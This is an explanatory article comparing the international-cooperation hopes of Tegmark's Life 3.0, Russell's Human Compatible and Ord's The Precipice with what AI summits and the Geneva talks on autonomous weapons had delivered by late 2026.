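# Early AI risk books' hopes for international cooperation, and what summits and treaty talks have delivered

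## What the three books asked governments to do

Governments, companies and researchers in different countries are trying to agree on how to build and use artificial intelligence (AI) safely. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. These weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. Serious talks on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, began in 2023, when the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park. Governments have since founded institutes to test advanced models, opened a Council of Europe convention for signature and started a scientific panel at the United Nations. As of December 2026, no international agreement limits the development of the most capable systems.

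Three popular books made the case for cooperation before most of the summits and treaty talks began. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Life 3.0* in August 2017. He is also co-founder and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017) announced the book alongside an open letter in which the heads of about 100 companies urged the UN to ban autonomous weapons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's leading textbook, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published *The Precipice* in March 2020.

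All three authors start from the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. They argue that a badly designed one could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. They also worry about race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers or states to cut back on safety in order to be first. A careful country gains little if a careless rival overtakes it, so safety requires diplomacy as well as engineering.

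The books found readers in government. The author's note in *Human Compatible* describes Russell as an adviser to Downing Street and the UN on the risks of AI. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord recalled that one British prime minister had quoted *The Precipice* in a speech to the UN and that another had organized a summit around existential risk from AI. The books' tone helped; Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called *Human Compatible* "bizarrely normal" because Russell discussed superintelligence without sounding strange.

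### Declarations, treaties and the consensus rule

Whether the authors got what they wanted depends partly on what counts as an agreement. Governments most often issue a political declaration, a joint statement that creates no legal duty, though a government that ignores one may lose credibility.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds, under international law, only the states that have ratified it, and only once it has entered into force. Signing comes earlier and commits a state to much less. The signatory announces that it intends to join and must not undermine the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. It formally accepts the treaty's obligations by ratifying, which in many countries parliament has to approve first. Those obligations begin when the treaty enters into force. The treaty's text sets the condition for this, usually a minimum number of ratifications.

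The treaty banning nuclear test explosions stalled at more than one of these points. It was negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. India did so in August 1996. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority, and the Assembly adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and thirty years later several of them, including the United States and China, still have not. Monitoring stations around the world already detect explosions as part of the treaty's verification system, which lets parties check that others are complying, even though the treaty is not yet in force.

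For AI, which countries join a treaty matters even more than how many do, because American and Chinese companies build most frontier models. A treaty without those two countries would not cover most of the developers.

### *Life 3.0*: principles and imagined futures

Tegmark closes *Life 3.0* with the Asilomar AI Principles. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, company founders and scholars to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Russell sat on a panel there with Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported, a threshold that favoured wording few people would object to.

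One of the 23 principles, the Race Avoidance Principle, deals with competition between developers. Kumar quotes it: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards." It is one of the easier principles to check against events because it specifies who should act and what they should do. However, it applies to teams of developers and does not mention governments.

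The AI Arms Race Principle implicitly concerns governments. Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, quotes it in full: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It does not say who should avoid it. Conn put the principle to several researchers for the institute's own website, and their reactions were cooler than one might expect from a friendly audience. Dan Weld of the University of Washington complained that it lacked any "operational form". He pointed out that a race has two sides, and each can insist that it is only improving its weapons and that the other should relax. Bart Selman of Cornell agreed that states should avoid such a race but thought it much harder to say whether they could. He wanted the kind of discussion that had once taken place over atomic and biological weapons. Anca Dragan of Berkeley assumed that the answer would have to be international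 treaties, which the principle does not mention.

Conn adds that the arms race principle covers only lethal autonomous weapons, and that the race avoidance principle is about companies. Neither principle addresses a race between states to build the most capable general-purpose AI, a gap that later events have made conspicuous.

The Common Good Principle, the last on the list, comes closest to filling that gap. Under it, developers should build superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organisation. A national programme to win a decisive lead would violate that. But the principle doesn't specify who should judge whose benefit a project serves, and any government could sign it while believing that its own victory would be best for everyone. Another of the longer-term principles calls for strict safety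 and control measures on AI systems that improve or copy themselves, but it also leaves open who should impose them. Only one of the 23 principles mentions policymakers, and it recommends only a healthy exchange between them and researchers.

Tegmark thinks harder about enforcement in the fifth chapter, which imagines twelve possible aftermaths of the arrival of advanced AI. In several of them nobody builds a superintelligence, or somebody stops a second one from appearing:

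- In the "gatekeeper" future, people build a single superintelligence whose goal is to prevent the creation of any other, and to interfere as little as possible beyond that. Helpful robots of slightly less than human intelligence abound, while technical progress stalls for good.
- In the "1984" future, human beings do the policing. A worldwide surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and watches everyone closely enough to enforce the ban.
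- In the "reversion" future, humanity gives up advanced technology and returns to a simpler life in the manner of the Amish.
- In the "self-destruction" future, humanity dies out by some other means, such as nuclear war, before superintelligence arrives.

None of Tegmark's twelve futures has separate states agreeing by treaty not to build superintelligence and then checking on one another. Where superintelligence is prevented, it is by a machine, a global police state, the loss of technology or human extinction. Readers could easily conclude that lasting restraint isn't worth the sacrifice, although Tegmark offers the futures as prompts for discussion rather than as forecasts or policies. The institute ran an online survey alongside the book so that readers could give their own views of what should happen.

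*Life 3.0* asks very little of governments except on weapons, where Tegmark wanted an international ban. It asks developers to cooperate and expresses the hope that states will come to share the ideals in the Common Good Principle and act on them.

### *Human Compatible*: science before regulation

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) explains more definitely why rivals should cooperate. His account, in chapter 7 ("AI: A Different Approach"), begins with self-driving cars. The first company to sell a fully autonomous car would win a large share of the market, collect more data than its competitors and use the data to improve the car further. Ride-hailing firms such as Uber could quickly go out of business if a competitor launched one first. Russell argues that this pressure leads companies to favor impressive demonstrations and premature launches over careful engineering.

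Countries face a similar temptation. Russell lists the multibillion-dollar investment plans of the United States, China, France, Britain and the European Union, and cites Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Russell calls the remark essentially correct because advanced AI would raise productivity and speed up innovation in almost every area, and an owner who refused to share it could outcompete any rival.

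The claim about racing rests on a distinction from game theory between zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, and negative-sum games, in which the players together end up worse off. Russell says human-level AI is not zero-sum, because nobody loses anything when its owner shares it. But he considers it a negative-sum game to race to build it before anyone has solved the control problem, the problem of keeping power over machines more capable than ourselves. He puts the payoff for everyone at minus infinity. Taken literally, that figure means no prize is large enough to justify any risk of disaster. If a racing state expects disaster with probability *p* and a prize worth *W* otherwise, its expected payoff is *p* × (−∞) + (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is minus infinity for any *p* above zero. A later section, "Whether the books' argument for cooperation holds", tests the claim.

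Russell calls for technical work rather than a treaty, arguing that AI researchers have only limited influence over global policy. They can describe benefits, warn of misuse and sketch likely developments, but their most important task is to design systems that are, as far as possible, provably safe and beneficial. Russell writes that it will make sense to attempt general regulation of AI only after that.

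Russell explains why in the tenth chapter, "Problem Solved?". He could find no recommendation on keeping control of AI that a government could put into practice at the time. Even if a legislature were willing to require AI systems to be "safe and controllable", the law would have no effect, because the words had no precise meaning and engineers had no widely known method for meeting such a requirement.

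Russell describes what regulation might look like once the science existed. Regulators could specify templates for software design, and developers would have to show that a product conformed to one before selling it or connecting it to the internet, much as an app must pass tests before it enters Apple's store. Companies could propose new templates if they supplied proofs of safety. The system would also include channels for reporting problems and updating faulty systems. Russell compares this with medicine, where companies must show in clinical trials that a drug is safe and works before they may sell it, and says the software industry has no equivalent rules. He expects Silicon Valley to resist, and hopes it will not take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to overcome that resistance.

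This order of events is in tension with advice that Russell quotes in the seventh chapter. The biologist Paul Berg helped to organise an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in 1975, where scientists set limits on genetic engineering. In 2008, Berg concluded that publicly funded scientists should join with the public to regulate a new technology as early as possible, because it is too late once corporate scientists dominate the field. Russell writes that corporations probably already accounted for most spending on AI research in 2019. Berg's reasoning therefore suggests that the time to make rules was already passing, even though Russell's implied that it had not yet come.

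#### Many hands

Russell compares AI with nuclear technology to explain why AI would be harder to govern. After the Second World War, the United States controlled nuclear technology. President Eisenhower proposed an international body to the UN in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. Russell calls it the sole global overseer for the safe and beneficial development of nuclear energy. Control of AI is spread among many governments, companies and universities. The United States, China and the EU fund a great deal of research, but almost all of it takes place outside secure national laboratories. Russell names Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM as the leading American companies, and Tencent, Baidu and to some extent Alibaba as the leading Chinese ones. University researchers belong to an open international community with shared conferences and professional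 societies.

The comparison leads Russell to look for bodies with the power to convene people, not to propose an atomic agency for AI. The UN can bring together governments and researchers, the World Economic Forum can bring together governments and corporations, and professional societies can gather researchers. The Partnership on AI, an industry consortium whose members included all the companies above except Tencent and Alibaba, had promised cooperation on safety. The G7 group of wealthy democracies had proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, hoping it would grow into something like the UN's climate panel, which summarizes climate science for governments.

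Russell took some comfort in the fact that all these players, despite their different interests, want to keep control over AI systems as the systems grow more powerful. He noted drily that the World Economic Forum had counted nearly three hundred separate efforts to write ethical principles for AI. He saw real progress "at least around the edges", in rules on privacy, self-driving cars, explanations of automated decisions and machines that impersonate people.

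The most concrete request to governments in *Human Compatible* concerns crime. Terrorists, criminals and rogue states would have reason to evade any limits on the design of AI, and Russell worries less that their schemes would succeed than that they would lose control of badly designed systems. He suggests that a good first step would be a coordinated international campaign against cybercrime, including an expansion of the Budapest Convention. Members of that binding treaty, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, outlaw certain computer crimes and help each other investigate them. Russell sees it as an organisational template for future efforts to stop uncontrolled AI programs from emerging. Neither of the other two books comes closer to suggesting a legal model for a treaty on dangerous AI. However, the convention is aimed at criminals and does not limit what the governments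 that sign it, or their leading companies, may build.

#### Could states stop the research?

In the sixth chapter, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", Russell discusses halting AI research, mainly to answer critics who say that nobody can control research. He cites genetics as a counterexample. The meetings at Asilomar led to a moratorium on certain experiments and then to guidelines that matched safeguards to risks and ruled out some experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which fund most of the country's basic medical research, made following those guidelines a condition of funding. A later ban on funding heritable changes to the human genome preceded legal prohibitions in more than fifty countries. An international outcry followed when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that edited embryos had led to live births.

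Russell argued that restraint on human germline editing shows humanity can hold back from a field with enormous potential. The fear that a ban would merely drive the work underground or abroad had not come true. But germline editing is easy to identify, requires special equipment and human subjects, and falls within a branch of medicine that authorities already supervise closely. General-purpose AI had none of these features, and Russell wrote that nobody had yet suggested a plausible form for a regulation to curtail AI research.

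Russell did not want a ban on AI research either. The chapter argues that people who warn of the risks were not asking for limits on research, any more than someone who worries about reactor leaks wants to ban nuclear physics. Slate Star Codex notes that the debate ends with a quotation in which sceptics and believers want the same thing: a few bright people working on the problem, and no panic or attempt to ban AI research. Russell goes a little further in answering a question from a 2018 workshop, which asked what participants would do if they knew for certain that superintelligence was a decade away. Russell would persuade developers to postpone general-purpose agents, which choose their own actions in the world, and to build systems that only answer questions. Russell reasoned that a question-answering system would still be worth trillions of dollars, so developers might accept the restriction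 without compulsion.

### *The Precipice*: a strategy for all existential risks

Ord's book covers asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as well as AI, and its largest proposals apply to all of these risks. The central idea is existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. In the opening pages, quoted by Milan in *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, Ord asks humanity to manage today's risks, avert tomorrow's and become a society that will never again pose such risks to itself. Ord later said that managing present risks must be followed by international norms, then treaties, then governance, over decades.

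The requests about AI are much smaller. Appendix F lists policy and research recommendations under separate headings, and *Thoughts on Toby Ord’s policy & research recommendations*, a commentary that its author drafted in April 2020, reproduces the four that Ord makes under "Unaligned Artificial Intelligence", meaning AI whose goals do not match human values:

- "Foster international collaboration on safety and risk management."
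- Explore options for governing advanced AI.
- Carry out technical research on aligning advanced AI with human values.
- Carry out technical research on other aspects of safety, such as secure containment and tripwires.

The last two are tasks for scientists. The governance items use the verbs "foster" and "explore", with no deadline, institution or named state. They look especially weak beside Ord's estimates of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a century.

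| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Specific recommendations in Appendix F |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 4 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 6 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 8 |
| Natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Apart from the first two rows, the list gets longer as the danger gets smaller. The requests also get more specific. For the treaty that bans biological weapons, Ord asks governments to raise the budget from $1.4 million to $80 million and add a power to investigate suspected breaches. On nuclear weapons, Ord wants the United States and Russia to renew a particular arms control agreement before a particular date. Ord says international regulation will be necessary if companies that manufacture DNA don't voluntarily screen every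 order for dangerous pathogens, but he proposes no such fallback for AI.

A likely explanation is that nobody knew what to ask for. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations* makes that guess about the row with no recommendations at all, suggesting that Ord may have wanted to list only concrete steps that someone could take at once. The explanation also fits AI, which in 2020 had no convention to fund or agreement to renew. The omissions the commentary identifies under AI are research topics, such as the structure of human values and a more formal statement of the arguments about risk. It does not mention the absence of a treaty, although the commentator was plainly prepared to ask for more, since the suggestions on laboratory accidents include stricter standards, more enforcement and a ban on some kinds of research.

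#### Institutions, world government and a new crime

The seventh chapter, "Safeguarding Humanity", contains Ord's wider case for international institutions. Every country benefits when existential risk falls, so each has a reason to leave the work of reducing it to others. *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* reprints Ord's contribution to a United Nations Development Programme report, which develops the idea. An institution for existential security would need the best available forecasting to see dangers early. It would need the trust of the public and of elites in many countries, perhaps on the model of the UN's climate panel. It would also need strong powers to coordinate countries, because the burdens of avoiding a risk fall unevenly even when everyone benefits. Above all, states would have to be willing to give up some sovereignty and to sustain that commitment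 for generations. Ord compares creating such an institution to writing a constitution for humanity.

Ord conceded that states did not yet want such an institution, but expected a shock to change their minds, as the Second World War had prepared the way for the UN. The publishers of the reprint were unpersuaded because they doubted that political elites could produce the necessary trust, which they thought would have to grow from communities.

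Ord does not call for world government. *Existential Risk to the Future of Humanity*, a critical review, reports that he calls it "a slippery idea" and warns of tyranny. The term is slippery because people use it for anything from a world whose states can no longer make war on one another to a single global state. A single state could become a permanent tyranny, which on Ord's definition would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers the fewest binding rules that would stop one or two countries from endangering everybody. The reviewer wanted far more, and objected that Ord relies on a 1997 UNESCO declaration about duties to future generations, which changes no institution. The objection has some force, since such a declaration creates no legal duty.

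The boldest legal suggestion in *The Precipice* would create such a duty. Ord wants international law to prohibit and punish deliberately or recklessly imposing a risk of extinction. National law would not be enough, because those who impose the risk might be governments or heads of state, whom their own courts may be unable to reach. A leader who meant no harm but ignored a known danger could still be guilty, and so, in principle, could the head of an AI project. But in Appendix F, Ord asks only that someone investigate the possibility. A prosecutor would also face the same obstacle as Russell's regulator, because recklessness is hard to prove without an agreed standard of safe development.

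Ord argued for speeding up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones, and did not ask for a general halt to technology. Of the three authors, he had the most ambitious hopes for international law, but his requests about AI were among the vaguest.

### The missing treaty, and what to look for

None of the three books proposes a treaty to limit the development of AI itself. Nor do they suggest a measurable threshold at which legal duties would begin, such as an amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). The leading systems of the time help explain this. Ord recalls that when *The Precipice* went to press, the most advanced work on general AI consisted of game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. Few people in government saw a reason to restrict those, and Russell thought it quite unlikely that superintelligence would arrive within the next few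 years.

There were also political reasons for restraint. Russell describes a visit to Downing Street in 2016, where the prime minister's advisers feared that AI would meet the same fate as genetically modified crops, which they thought Europe had regulated too early and too heavily. Russell thought the worry partly valid. A debate that split into camps for and against AI would silence the experts best able to solve the problem, so there was a tactical case for presenting safety as part of good engineering and not mentioning prohibition. That approach may well have won the books a hearing, but it also meant that governments had no draft to debate when they began to take the subject seriously.

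Some of what the authors wanted was a request and some of it a hope, but together their books lead to five expectations that one can compare with the record:

- Shared principles. Governments, including rival ones, put their names to common principles for advanced AI, as researchers did at Asilomar.
- A shared science of risk. An international panel assesses the dangers, and governments with opposed interests accept its findings as a basis for discussion.
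- Cooperation between rivals. Competing companies, and above all the United States and China, work together on safety or hold back together when speed would give one of them an advantage.
- A weapons treaty. A binding agreement on autonomous weapons enters into force, with the states that build such weapons among its parties.
- Lasting institutions. At least one international body gains a mandate, money and powers over AI that survive a change of government in its leading member states.

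## The talks on a treaty against autonomous weapons

Tegmark and Russell campaigned for only one AI treaty, a ban on autonomous weapons, so the talks on it are the most direct test of their hopes. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on an "instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding.

### The case for a ban

Tegmark describes the danger in the third chapter of *Life 3.0*, part of which Gizmodo published as *Why Banning Killer AI Is Easier Said Than Done*. He expects small killer drones to cost little more than a smartphone once factories mass-produce them. A user would upload a photograph and an address, and the drone would find the person, kill them and destroy itself, leaving no sign of who had sent it. Someone bent on ethnic cleansing could program it to attack only people of a certain skin colour. Tegmark credits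 Russell with observing that smarter weapons need less explosive to kill each person. A drone the size of a bumblebee could kill by shooting someone in the eye, and one truck could carry a million such drones.

Unlike remote-controlled drones, autonomous ones don't need pilots, so a handful of people could launch a million of them. Russell therefore regards them as potential weapons of mass destruction. He helped the Future of Life Institute make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of these drones murder politicians and students. Campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva in November 2017.

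The institute had begun its campaign with an open letter in July 2015. The signatories, who included Russell, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and thousands of AI researchers, called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They predicted that these weapons would otherwise become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every army and soon available on the black market. They noted that most chemists and biologists have no wish to build weapons, and that both professions supported the treaties banning chemical and biological ones. They thought AI researchers should likewise support a ban in their own field.

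In July 2018 the institute published a pledge that asked signatories to restrain themselves as well as lobby governments. They promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 organisations, including DeepMind, and some 2,400 individuals signed it. Nobody can enforce the pledge, and company policies change. In February 2025 Google, which owns DeepMind, dropped its own separate commitment not to build AI for weapons.

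Neither document explains why a superpower would give up a weapon it could build better than anyone else. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark answers with an explanation he heard from Henry Kissinger, who was President Nixon's national security adviser when the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. Kissinger told him that the country already led the world in conventional and nuclear forces, so it had more to lose than to gain from an arms race in a cheap alternative. Tegmark and Russell thought the same reasoning applied to autonomous weapons, which would help small states and terrorists most. This is probably their best argument, because it relies on self-interest rather than goodwill. It also implies that the United States should lead the push for a ban, but by 2025 the American government was voting against even starting negotiations.

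#### Could anyone enforce it?

A common objection to a ban is that only law-abiding countries would obey it. Some critics therefore prefer to allow autonomous weapons as long as engineers program them to attack only enemy soldiers. Tegmark replies that this would be no easier to enforce, because anyone who doubts that an enemy would obey a ban on production has at least as much reason to doubt that it would make its weapons perfectly ethical.

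This defeats the proposal for ethical killer robots, but it does not answer someone who thinks neither rule can be enforced. Chemical weapons need factories and ingredients that inspectors can look for, but a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one may have the same body, camera and explosive, and differ only in software that the owner could replace after the inspectors left. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

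Still, a ban could achieve much of what Tegmark and Russell wanted even if some governments secretly broke it. Their worst scenarios depend on mass production and open sale, which are harder to hide than a military laboratory. Such a ban could keep the price of autonomous weapons well above that of a smartphone.

### How the weapons convention works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 parties. It is a framework convention, to which states add a separate protocol for each type of weapon (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). There are five protocols so far, and the most recent, from 2003, covers explosive remnants of war. Campaigners particularly like the 1995 protocol on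 blinding lasers, because states agreed to it before any army had put such lasers into general use.

To create a sixth protocol, the parties would first have to give a mandate to a group of governmental experts, which any party may join. The mandate determines whether the experts may negotiate or only discuss, and what kind of document they should produce. If the experts agree on a text, the parties decide whether to adopt it as a protocol. Each state then chooses whether to ratify it.

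The consensus rule applies at every stage before ratification, so a single state can block progress by objecting to an agenda, a mandate or one word. A state can avoid a protocol's obligations by not ratifying it, but blocking the text also prevents other states from creating a rule in that forum, which spares the objector the embarrassment of standing outside one.

Since 2024, the expert group's Dutch chair has circulated a draft called the "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The experts accepted this wording provisionally, on the understanding that no part of the text has consensus until the whole text does. The definition would not ban anything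 by itself. Many states favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit systems that nobody could use lawfully and restrict the others, for example by limiting where they operate or what kinds of target they may attack.

### Twelve years of preparation

Diplomats and specialists first met informally, from 2014 to 2016. The convention's Fifth Review Conference set up the expert group in December 2016, and in 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. Supporters of a treaty tried and failed to get a mandate to negotiate one at the Sixth Review Conference in 2021.

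In 2023 the parties compromised and asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts could write down what an agreement might contain but could not say whether it would be a treaty. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a good enough basis for negotiations. According to Automated Decision Research, more than 70 countries took that view a year later. Formal progress was slower. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records, and delegations skipped the general debate.

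The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Earlier that day, Le Poidevin (2026) had reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian resistance might prevent any agreement. The two countries let the report through after removing or softening many of its provisions, a process that one person familiar with the talks described to the *Washington Post* as "death by a thousand paper cuts".

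Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The figures below come from its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state. The full Assembly votes again some weeks later, usually with a similar result. In December 2024 it adopted that year's resolution by 166 votes to 3.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
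|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The most important change is the American vote, since Russia was the only major military power among the opponents in 2024. The 2026 resolution was also more direct. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Assembly's members used it to call on the parties to the weapons convention to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". But General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the convention's parties still had to agree unanimously.

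### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

The parties had two proposals to consider when they met in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol in 2028. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for a binding agreement before he left office at the end of 2026.

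Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, Løvold (2026) had predicted a fight over the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) relays reports from Politico and NPR that Russia kept the observers out and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines.

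#### How many states wanted a treaty?

Campaigners and journalists gave several figures for the majority. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's count halfway through the conference. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they were about three-quarters of its members. A wider tally of national positions, which includes statements made elsewhere, reached 130. Less than three weeks before the conference began, 163 states had voted for the General Assembly resolution.

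The gap between 98 and 163 comes partly from the resolution's wording. It mentioned "an instrument", which a government could vote for without accepting a treaty. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Israel, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had resisted binding rules in Geneva. None of the last four had voted against the resolution. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. The vote of 163 to 5 therefore made opponents of binding rules look more isolated than they were.

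#### One night of drafting

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, and his judgement of the result reflects that. But his sequence of drafts is specific and consistent with the agencies' shorter reports.

| Time | Mandate under discussion |
|---|---|
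| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same text, with its main terms in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
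| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Supporters of a treaty made most of the concessions, hoping to bring in Russia and the United States. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the pro-treaty countries softened their position in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m.

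Under the decision, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and will report back in 2028. The parties did not decide whether the instrument will be a protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines, and either Russia or the United States can veto a protocol when the question returns.

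The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Tegmark took the more negative view, complaining that states had found it sufficient "to just talk about the issue" while the weapons enabled atrocities (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

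The Swiss view has some basis. The experts' previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they must produce the instrument itself. Treaty mandates also use the word "elaborate", as the General Assembly did in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote the UN convention on cybercrime. But that committee was told to elaborate a "convention", so its members knew from the start that they were writing a treaty. The Geneva mandate has no equivalent word, and the delegates deliberately removed "protocol" from it. Tegmark's description seems closer to the truth, at least until the United States or Russia changes its position.

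### The military case and the reply to it

Armies want autonomous weapons for reasons that Tegmark himself acknowledges. A drone that reacts instantly will usually beat one that waits for a pilot on the other side of the world. Machines can also replace soldiers who would otherwise die. They feel neither fear nor anger, and with good enough sensors they might kill fewer civilians by mistake. The war in Ukraine has added another reason, because both sides jam the radio links pilots use to steer drones, and a drone that can finish its attack alone is much harder to stop.

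Governments that make this case add that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, so voluntary guidelines would be enough. They are also investing heavily in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before US diplomats asked for five more years of discussion.

Tegmark replies that proponents of the humanitarian argument rely on two incompatible assumptions. They hold that trained soldiers from civilised countries break the rules of war so often that robots would do better, but they must also assume that dictators and terrorists respect those rules enough never to use the same robots for massacres.

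On speed, he recalls occasions when a person's hesitation prevented a catastrophe. In 1962 the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that American ships had surrounded. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre, correctly judged that a computer warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. These cases are good reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but they are less relevant to a small drone hunting tanks.

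A third story in the same chapter complicates the campaigners' position. In 1988 the captain of the USS *Vincennes* approved an attack on what he took to be an Iranian fighter. It was an airliner, and all 290 people on board died. The ship's automated defences had a human in the loop, but he was under pressure and had a confusing display in front of him. A rule requiring only that a person approve each attack would not have prevented this, which is why the 2015 letter called for *meaningful* control. Diplomats then have to define "meaningful", and a stricter definition puts more existing weapons at risk of being banned.

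The argument from jamming is the hardest for supporters of a ban to answer, because it appeals to countries defending themselves as much as to aggressors. The two-tier approach partly answers it. States could allow a drone to pursue an armoured vehicle on its own across an empty battlefield and still outlaw one that uses facial recognition to hunt people. The International Committee of the Red Cross, long a guardian of humanitarian law, recommends rules along these lines. The treaty most supporters now seek is therefore narrower than the total ban the phrase "killer robots" suggests, and an army could accept it and still keep most of what it wants.

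Delay is making a treaty harder to reach, however. In 2017 Tegmark wrote that, according to defence officials, every deployed weapon had a human in the loop, except simple devices such as landmines. By November 2026 activists said that armies had already used drones capable of striking independently in a few conflicts, and there were reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine. States banned blinding lasers when hardly any generals depended on them, and each year that is less true of autonomous weapons.

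### The landmine route

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to act outside the convention. States have done this before, to ban anti-personnel mines. In May 1996 the convention's parties tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign one. The negotiators agreed to decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, and they finished the text in September 1997. That December, 122 states signed the treaty, and it entered into force in March 1999.

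The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, but it was still a considerable success. More than 160 states became parties, legal trade in the mines almost disappeared, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. The United States largely stopped using and exporting them, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty has been weakest where its members feel most threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia.

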